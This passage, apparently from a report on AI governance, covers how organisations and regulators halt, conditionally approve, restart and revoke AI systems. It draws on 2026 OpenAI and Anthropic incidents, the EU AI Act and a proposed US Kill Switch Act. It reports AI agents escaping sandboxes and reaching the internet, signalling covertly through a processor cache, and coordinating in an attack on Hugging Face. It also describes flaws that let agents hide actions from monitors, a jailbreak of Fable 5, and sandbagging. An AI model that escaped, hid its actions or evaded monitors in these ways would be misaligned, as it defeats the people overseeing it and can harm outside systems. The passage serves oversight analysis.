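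Even an alert from a fairly accurate monitor may not meet that standard. Suppose a fault is present at one check in 100, and the monitor catches 90% of faults but raises a false alarm at 5% of the other checks. In 10,000 checks it produces 90 true alerts and 495 false ones, so only 15% of alerts are real. A delegate who halted the agent at every alert would do more harm than good. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1%, the monitor would produce 99 false alerts, so 48% of alerts would be real and halting at every alert would be worthwhile.

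OpenAI's 30-minute rule gives responders time to rule out a false alarm, but the agents can keep working during the check. That is sensible when most alerts are false and the possible harm is modest. The company says it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdowns for severe problems, which would remove the wait. Whether that would be better depends partly on how often its monitors are wrong. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how many false alerts have led to interventions.

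The possible damage matters just as much. If an agent's useful work is worth $2,000 an hour, but it might be breaking into a hospital's network and doing $600,000 of harm an hour, even a 1 in 300 chance of that harm justifies stopping it. Waiting half an hour to check a doubtful alert before stopping the agent would be a mistake.

Frequent needless halts can also make later halts slower, because staff learn to distrust the alerts. A short deadline leaves little time to find a narrower halt. Anthropic, for example, had 90 minutes to obey the government's June order about foreign users.

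Early explanations of an incident may also be wrong. Perez notes that the first account of the Hugging Face attack described a single system straying from its task. Reports published in August described hundreds of agents working together. OpenAI had good reason to halt the evaluation under either account, but the fixes would have differed. Retraining one model would not have closed the message board that the other agents were using to share what they had found.

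## Approving with conditions and deciding when to restart

A committee can approve a system on modified terms instead of releasing it in full or refusing it. It can use similar terms to restart a halted system in steps.

Modification works best when the danger is confined to one part of a system. OpenAI could restrict GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions and release the rest. The dishonesty that led the company to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra would have been harder to isolate, because a model can mislead its users in any task.

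### Five kinds of condition

| Condition | Risk it reduces | How to check compliance | How it erodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited users | Misuse by strangers | Compare access logs with the approved list | The list grows, or users share accounts |
| Removed functions | Harm from one dangerous capability | Ask testers to try to get the function back | Users find a way round the limit, or an update restores the function |
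| Staged release | Faults that appear only in ordinary use | Compare each stage's results with criteria set beforehand | Launch dates replace the criteria |
| Added monitoring | Harm that nobody notices | Plant known violations and count the alerts | Staff exempt some activity or stop reading the alerts |
| Review date | An approval that outlasts the reasons for it | Look for a recorded decision by that date | The committee postpones the review or renews without new evidence |

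OpenAI combined several of these measures for GPT-6 Astra. In late August 2026, it was still delaying the model while it re-evaluated its safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity and said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. It began the rollout two days later with a limited set of organisations, and planned to soon give paying ChatGPT users a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

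Limiting who can use a model suits cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. A hospital's security team and a criminal may both ask a model to find flaws in the hospital's network. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, written before Astra's release, concedes that no system can completely prevent misuse without severely affecting defensive work. The company therefore planned "trusted access" programmes for defenders, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports. Such a programme depends on its identity checks. If a security firm has 50 approved employees, a thief who steals any one of their passwords gets the same access as an approved tester.

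The public version of Astra refuses certain requests, but a user who gets round the refusal can still use the capability. Taking away an agent's password, by contrast, removes the ability itself. Before a committee accepts that developers have "removed" a function, it should ask whether the system can no longer perform it or only refuses to.

A condition on one product can also fail to cover another product with the same capability. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, a separate cybersecurity product, on 5 November. A committee that wants to restrict a capability should write the condition to cover every product that offers it.

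Releasing a system in stages limits the damage from a fault and gives the company a chance to find it. Suppose a company gives a new agent to 10,000 of its one million customers. A fault that harms one customer in 2,000 has a 99% chance of harming at least one person in this stage, and would harm about five on average. A fault that harms one in 50,000 has only an 18% chance of harming anyone in this stage, but would harm about 20 people in the full release. A small first stage is even less useful against deliberate misuse, since an attacker can wait for the full release. And if managers have already fixed the date of the second stage, they may not use the evidence from the first.

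Since 7 August, OpenAI has also made monitoring a condition of using Astra with tools inside the company, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

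When monitoring is expensive, managers have a reason to exempt activity they consider safe, and they can be wrong about what is safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company left the tests behind the Hugging Face attack unmonitored because it had underestimated the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

A review date is most effective when the approval expires unless someone renews it. Otherwise, managers who like the existing terms can keep postponing the review. The federal rule requiring chief AI officers to recertify each waiver every year sets a regular deadline for a decision, though an officer could still sign the same waiver again without reviewing it.

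### Writing a restart condition

When a halt begins, the committee should write down the condition for restarting, including what evidence it wants and who will judge that evidence. If it waits a month, staff will have put a lot of work into a fix, customers will be complaining, and the committee may be tempted to set the standard at whatever the fix has achieved.

Suppose the phone company has halted the agent that cut off paying customers. The company could restart it once engineers have explained the fault, the corrected agent has handled 3,000 past accounts without a wrongful disconnection, and the head of customer complaints has checked the results.

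The number 3,000 comes from a simple calculation. If the agent still made a mistake in one account in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 correct results in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect result would be good evidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000. A perfect result on 300 accounts would be equally strong evidence, but only that the rate is below one in 100.

This calculation assumes that the accounts resemble those the agent will encounter and that the agent behaves the same way in use as in the test. The second assumption is risky because a capable model may recognise a test. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed "sandbagging", in which a model intentionally underperforms, among the risks for which the company was still developing evaluations.

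The main objection to writing the condition early is that the cause may still be unknown, as it was after the Hugging Face attack. The committee can reduce this problem by describing the result it wants, such as "no agent can contact another without permission", and leaving engineers to work out the cause. It can add requirements as it learns more, but should have to give written reasons for dropping any.

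A halt can end in stages. Anthropic brought Claude Fable 5 back this way after the government's June order. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then decided separately whether each research workload could resume. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved workloads into the more secure environments, so that researchers could resume studying the problem before other teams resumed building products.

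In August, OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run would wait while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", but it did not say how much evidence would be enough. It started the run on 28 August. OpenAI may have had a precise internal standard, but outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence met it.

### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

By September, OpenAI had cut its frontier models off from the live internet during training and given them an "offline world" of saved web pages. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, one model still reached an outside chatbot by exploiting an error in the settings of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as internal use of those models with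 tools.

Reports disagree about when the model escaped. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives the date as 2 September, but OpenAI's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives 20 September. The later date also fits the length of the pause, since OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes a pause of "11 days".

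OpenAI announced a condition for restarting training within days of the incident. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. The condition did not specify which safeguards were needed or what evidence would justify that confidence, and it left the judgment to OpenAI.

During the pause, OpenAI gathered more specific evidence by having teams of agents, running on its most capable cyber models, try to break out of its research environments. This is a form of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI had kept a few connections open for measurements, logging and authentication, and Business Standard quotes the company as saying the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services".

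Some agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents that were supposed to be isolated also communicated by changing data in a processor's cache (its fast temporary memory) and timing how long the data took to load. OpenAI patched software, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed.

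One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, explains that developers had corrected the cause in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew that it created a security problem. They did not release a new version at the time, so people using the published version did not get the fix. A restart condition should therefore require someone to check that a fix works on the machines that will run the system, not just that an engineer has written it.

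After the tests, OpenAI reported only that it had found no easy way for agents to get online undetected, according to Asianet Newsable. An agent might still find a difficult route, or take an easy one and set off an alarm. The safety of the restart therefore depended partly on the monitors working and on someone stopping the agent in time.

OpenAI's public account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, appeared on 23 October, 22 days after training resumed. The company had good reason to hold back some details, because other organisations needed time to repair the same software. But it could have published its standard for restarting without revealing the software's flaws.

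OpenAI resumed training on the condition that its frontier models train without live internet access until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget notes that the company did not explain what those improvements would look like. If OpenAI later reconnects its models, outsiders will have no published test for judging the decision.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

METR and Redwood Research had already reviewed OpenAI's monitoring in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, to find out how much of its internal agent activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could evade or disable the monitors. They published a summary on 22 October, the day before OpenAI published its account of the restart.

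The reviewers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that they also estimated the system could examine only 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. If the monitors caught 90% of the violations in the traffic they covered, and violations were equally common in the rest, they would catch 68% to 85% of all violations.

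OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. They had assessed the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July or earlier, and OpenAI was expanding it during the review. In November OpenAI said that it monitored all internal deployments that use tools, which would be a clear improvement if accurate.

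The findings show that OpenAI's confidence in its monitors needed an outside check, especially because it was relying on them to detect an escape. The findings do not prove that the monitors were inadequate on 1 October.

### Safety cases

A safety case could be more useful than a list of repairs to the people deciding on a restart. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because an argument that a model is safe to train offline does little to show that it would be safe with internet access.

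Safety cases came to AI from aviation and other safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In that paper, "safe enough" means posing no unacceptable risk, so a safety case can succeed without showing that the risk is zero.

A safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For OpenAI's restart, the main claim might be that models in training are acceptably unlikely to harm anyone outside the company. Three smaller claims could support it:

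- Agents rarely escape, as the red-teaming shows.
- Monitors notice most escapes, as tests with planted violations show.
- Staff can stop an escaped agent before it does damage, as timed drills show.

Setting out the argument this way lets a reviewer estimate how much each claim matters. Suppose agents escape in 1% of runs, monitors miss 10% of escapes, and staff act too late in 20% of the cases the monitors catch. If every escape not stopped in time does harm, agents cause harm in about 2.8 of every 1,000 runs. Perfect monitoring would reduce this only to 2, because staff would still act too late in 20% of cases. Halving the number of escapes would reduce it to 1.4.

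The calculation assumes that the failures are unrelated. If the flaw that lets an agent escape also disables the monitors, nobody notices any escape, and agents cause harm in 10 of every 1,000 runs. A reviewer should look for such shared weaknesses, which are easy to miss when separate teams supply the evidence for separate claims.

OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in frontier training on 28 September, three days before the restart. OpenAI still treats safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make rigorous because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Evidence about one model may therefore not hold for its successor. For example, red-teaming by today's best cyber models may miss a route that a more capable model would find in training.

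By 23 October, OpenAI was using safety cases, which included large-scale red-teaming, to decide whether to go ahead with training and testing its frontier models, according to its statement in ETV Bharat. It is therefore already making decisions with documents that may fall short of its own ideal. That is still better than restarting without a written argument, as long as readers do not assume these documents meet aviation's standards because they are also called safety cases.

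A safety case is also prone to bias, because the people who write it usually want permission to proceed. A committee can ask someone else to write an opposing case that sets out the most likely ways the system could still cause harm and any test results the safety case left out.

### Who should certify a restart

When a committee halts a system, the team responsible for it understands it best and can check a repair quickly. But the team may have missed the original fault, and it often has a deadline that depends on the restart decision. If the team certifies its own restart, the halt ends as soon as the team is satisfied with its own repair.

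OpenAI itself certified its October restart, and reports of the restart do not mention the SSC. Readers of its account also have to trust the company to disclose problems. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had reported them publicly, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Reuters also reported that OpenAI officials knew the company's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said the activity was not a security incident. Whoever certifies a restart therefore needs to see unusual behaviour that the company has not classed as an incident.

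A committee has more authority than an outside expert and less reason to hurry than the team, but its weakness is limited technical knowledge. The SSC's part-time directors, for example, might struggle to judge whether a network setting closes an escape route.

Outside evaluators can supply the missing expertise if they get enough access. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to the pilot. The two researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them and the devices they used had to stay on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it. The evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators expect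 greater transparency in future evaluations.

These limits were reasonable for a trial of the arrangement, and AI companies worry that evaluators could pass secrets to rivals. The same limits would be a serious problem in a certification, because the public could not tell whether the company had resolved the evaluators' main objection. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, citing CNBC, reports that Sam Altman promised in September to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. This access would help evaluators find faults, but they would also need permission to say publicly whether OpenAI had fixed those faults.

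It is best for the team to write the safety case, an outsider to test the repairs that the case depends on, and the committee to decide whether the evidence meets the condition it set when the halt began. Checking a known repair takes less time than searching a whole system for faults, so the outside test need not add weeks to every halt. The outsider should report directly to the committee, because managers who receive the report first could restart the system before the committee learns that a repair has failed.

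## Suspension and withdrawal orders from public authorities

A regulator or ministry can stop AI systems at companies that never agreed to its oversight, while a committee can stop only its own organisation's systems.

| | Committee's order | Public authority's order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Charter, contract or company policy | Statute or regulation |
| Notice | Whatever the committee's rules provide | Often a right to respond first, except in emergencies |
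| Evidence | Whatever persuades the committee | The findings the law requires |
| Appeal | Senior management or the full board | The authority itself, then a court |
| Penalty for disobeying | Dismissal or a contract claim | Fines and sometimes prosecution |

The law that gives a public authority its power also limits that power. A hospital committee can halt software because doctors no longer trust it, but a regulator that did the same without making the finding its statute requires could lose in court.

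### Stopping powers in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility among providers (which develop AI systems), deployers (which use them) and public authorities. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes hiring software, credit-scoring software and many medical devices.

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can interrupt them through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez points out that such requirements rarely settle who may stop the system or who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

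Article 26 partly fills this gap. Even without an order from a regulator, a deployer must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may pose an unreasonable risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the national regulator without undue delay. For example, if an employer's AI committee saw evidence that recruitment software was marking down applicants over 50, the employer would have to stop using it without waiting for the committee's next quarterly meeting.

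Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale, must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal blocks further supply, and a recall halts use by taking the system back from organisations that already have it or by disabling it.

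The authority sets the deadline, at most 15 working days. EU product law normally gives the company at least ten working days to respond before the authority acts, unless the matter is urgent. If the company misses the deadline, the authority can ban or recall the system in its own country. Other countries and the European Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case involves a prohibited use of AI. If nobody objects, the other countries must restrict the system too.

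This procedure works better for a biased hiring tool than for a fault that does harm quickly. If a regulator gave the phone company from the earlier example the full 15 working days (three weeks), its agent could cut off about 300,000 more customers before the deadline.

Article 93 covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission may "request" that a provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Unlike the delays that Kolter said OpenAI's committee can request, these requests are enforceable by a fine of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also negotiate first and make the provider's promises legally binding.

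Only some of these rules apply now. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

| Article | Who must or may act | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 14: stop function | Provider | December 2027 or August 2028 |
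| 26: suspension of use | Deployer | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 79: correction, withdrawal or recall | National authority | Since 2 August 2026 |
| 93: measures against general-purpose models | European Commission | Since 2 August 2026 |

Article 79 is therefore in force before most of the rules that authorities will use it to enforce. An authority can already act against a prohibited practice, such as social scoring, but it cannot yet order a company to withdraw a hiring tool for lacking a stop function.

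These powers are too new to have much of a record. Article 93 does not require the Commission to publish its requests, so early requests could remain private. The best-documented government order against a frontier model comes from the United States.

### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block potentially harmful requests.

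Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a prompting method that got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June.

Accounts of the next day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Both models were still online when the deadline passed.

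The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence "until further notice" before giving foreign nationals access, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had taken both models offline by about 10 p.m.

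| Step on 12 June | What it involved | Who would lose access |
|---|---|---|
| Reported phone call | Take both models down within 90 minutes | Everyone |
| Commerce's letter | Get a licence before giving foreign nationals access | Foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees |
| Anthropic's response | Disable both models | Everyone |

The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company could not sort its users by nationality. A company that already knew its users' nationalities could have cut off fewer of them.

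The government may have wanted the wider shutdown. According to a US official's account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that evening after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that account is accurate, the government got the worldwide withdrawal it wanted through an order that covered only foreign nationals.

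The order also affected companies that had built Fable 5 into their products. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every internal tool and automated agent that could send requests to either model. A foreign employee might be using Fable 5 through sales software without knowing it.

### The dispute over the evidence

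Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt all new releases.

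Anthropic later reported that less capable models had found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model the company tested could do the same, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, reached a similar view after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions ordinary defenders ask.

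*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a different account from David Sacks, a White House adviser. Sacks claimed that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

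Anthropic's comparison with other models shows that Amazon's method had not exposed any unusual ability, but officials could still worry that a better method would. A weakness in the safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous, and an official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level. The government has not published a specific finding that would let outsiders judge how likely a worse jailbreak was.

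The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. The government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos. Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China.

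Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The lack of published reasons made it hard to dispel the suspicion that the order was retaliation, though Hegseth's reaction does not prove it.

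### How access returned

The letter contained no published condition for restarting, so Anthropic had to negotiate to learn what would satisfy the government. It sent engineers to Washington that weekend and, according to the official who spoke to Axios, wanted to show that it had already resolved the problem. The NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged its changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more.

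On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. Mythos 5, the less restricted model, returned first because the government could limit who used it. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

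By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. An attacker who can keep trying may still get through. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and attempts were independent, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 63% of the time. But repeated attempts are easier to detect, and Anthropic says the answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests.

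Anthropic also promised government evaluators expanded early access to its most advanced models, prompt reports of significant jailbreaks and computing power for joint research, none of which the directive had required. Some of these commitments continued earlier cooperation, but an authority that can keep a product off the market can use that power to obtain commitments it could not order. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to the commitments.

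### Whether export law covers access to a model

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, so the letter's licence requirement could apply to sharing the technology with a French engineer working in San Francisco.

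The regulation cited in the letter covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, but the letter restricted people from every foreign country. It is also unclear whether a user who queries a model has received an export, because the user never sees the model's weights or source code, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

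Commerce could reply that users can reproduce some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them. According to the essay, this reply is unpersuasive because the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

Rozenshtein considers the government's authority more plausible. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might be covered. That theory supports controls on dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers, which the two sides dispute. Rozenshtein also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law went that far.

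Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, while one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal judge on 23 June to cancel it (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A company whose new model loses most of its value within months may not be able to wait for a court to rule, so even a legally doubtful order can succeed.

### What US law authorises

No federal statute gives an agency a general power to halt AI systems. The government has rules for its own systems, such as M-25-21, and can seek particular remedies, such as the deletion of a model. Perez finds that state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose but do not give officials the power to stop a system.

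President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409 ten days before the Fable directive. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The relevant section authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the order neither created nor removed the power Commerce used against Anthropic.

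Administration officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). But Anthropic released Fable on 9 June, and agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

The June directive has made the voluntary framework harder to refuse. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau can restrict access to their models if they bypass the framework. No interagency review preceded the June letter, and he testified that none was required. A developer deciding whether to cooperate must therefore consider that an order could come without warning.

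OpenAI received no such letter, but it delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest when the government asked it to. It released the model to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June and to the public in July. Perez traces the government's influence to voluntary testing agreements, but OpenAI also knew that Anthropic had just lost its two best models.

### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

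Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed a specific shutdown power in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which was introduced on 23 July 2026, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' record. Congress had not enacted it or any other federal regime for stopping AI by early October, when Perez completed his article.

A 13 July draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that sell access to such a system and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop the system, cut off users and suspend particular accounts.

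The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown, after determining that one of these incidents had occurred:

- the system interfered with a lawful shutdown instruction;
- its unintended conduct killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
- it hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

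The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would then check that it had, which matters because AI agents' own reports that they have stopped are unreliable.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. The draft sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one, so even a company that proved it had fixed the system would have no clear right to switch it back on.

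Disobeying an American emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue the smallest company covered earns from the system, but about 15% of a day's revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion a year. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.5 billion for the larger company, equal to 75 days of the maximum American penalty.

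The bill might not have covered either of the summer's best-known cases. The Secretary probably could not have used it against Fable 5, because a jailbreak that caused no serious harm is probably not one of the listed incidents. The draft also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI could have argued that this covered the Hugging Face attack because its agents were taking a security test. The government could have replied that breaking into another company's systems was no longer part of the test. Congress could settle this by limiting the exclusion to effects inside the test environment.

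A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu argues that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. The duty to maintain that ability may prove more useful than the emergency power, because it would apply before anything went wrong and a company's own committee could use the same controls for a narrower halt.

### Stopping rules in other laws

Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when the system may run again.

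The count gives equal weight to a minor policy and a major statute, so it does not measure how many AI systems the rules cover. But it shows that lawmakers have mostly left these questions to companies.

Perez proposes a duty to keep an agent stoppable at each place where someone could interrupt it. He would also give authorities an emergency power over infrastructure, letting them order a cloud provider to cut off an agent whose developer was slow or unreachable. Regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence. That right would have helped in the Fable dispute only if it had also led the government to share its own evidence.

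### The case for and against mandatory approval

A mandatory approval law would require a developer to get government permission before releasing a model. Amodei argued for a government veto in an essay published days before the Fable order. Rozenshtein recounts that Amodei wanted officials to be able to block a model found, "in light of third-party assessment, to present unacceptable risks". He also wanted safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His company's objection to the June order was consistent with this, since the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair statutory process.

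Sam Altman took the opposite position that month, urging Congress to reject mandatory approval and instead fund more testing at the Commerce Department (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). He wanted the government to hire more scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. Under his plan, officials would learn more about a dangerous model but would need some other power to stop it.

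Opponents of licensing also worry about competition. Danny Jenkins, who runs the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that restrictions would leave the United States behind and that criminals would ignore export rules. He would prefer the government to strengthen computer security. The case against restrictions is strongest when other models have similar abilities. If one model is well ahead, holding it back gives defenders time to repair their systems, but it also denies them a tool for finding the flaws.

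Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own benefit. An approval requirement could have that effect, because a large developer can afford a long review more easily than a new competitor. A law could reduce the problem by covering only the most capable models, as the Kill Switch Act does with its cost and revenue thresholds.

The Fable case offers limited support for requiring approval before release. Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, but Amazon found its jailbreak within days of the launch. An approval body relying on the same tests might well have passed the model. Even with an approval requirement, authorities would still need the power to act after release and a published standard for using it.

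Anthropic has proposed part of such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score very low on the first measure. The government might have scored it differently, but the two sides would at least have known which test results they disagreed about.

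The case also weakens the claim that rejecting an approval law keeps the government out of release decisions. A person familiar with the matter described the June order to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". Representative Gregory Meeks complained that policy was being made through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also called on Congress to pass a framework. People who disagree about approval laws can therefore agree that officials should have to give reasons and follow a known procedure when they stop a model.

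If Congress did require approval, it would have to decide what happens to a model when its review is late. Suppose reviewers can examine ten models a year and developers submit fifteen. If models must wait for a decision, the queue grows by five a year, and safe models wait behind dangerous ones. If a model may be released after 30 days without an answer, a third of them are released unexamined. More reviewers would help under either rule, so Congress would need the testing staff Altman asked for even if it rejected his view on approval.

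## Revoking approvals, permissions and released models

A committee may later want to revoke its approval of a system. After a revocation, the organisation needs a new approval, whereas a halt ends once staff meet the restart condition.

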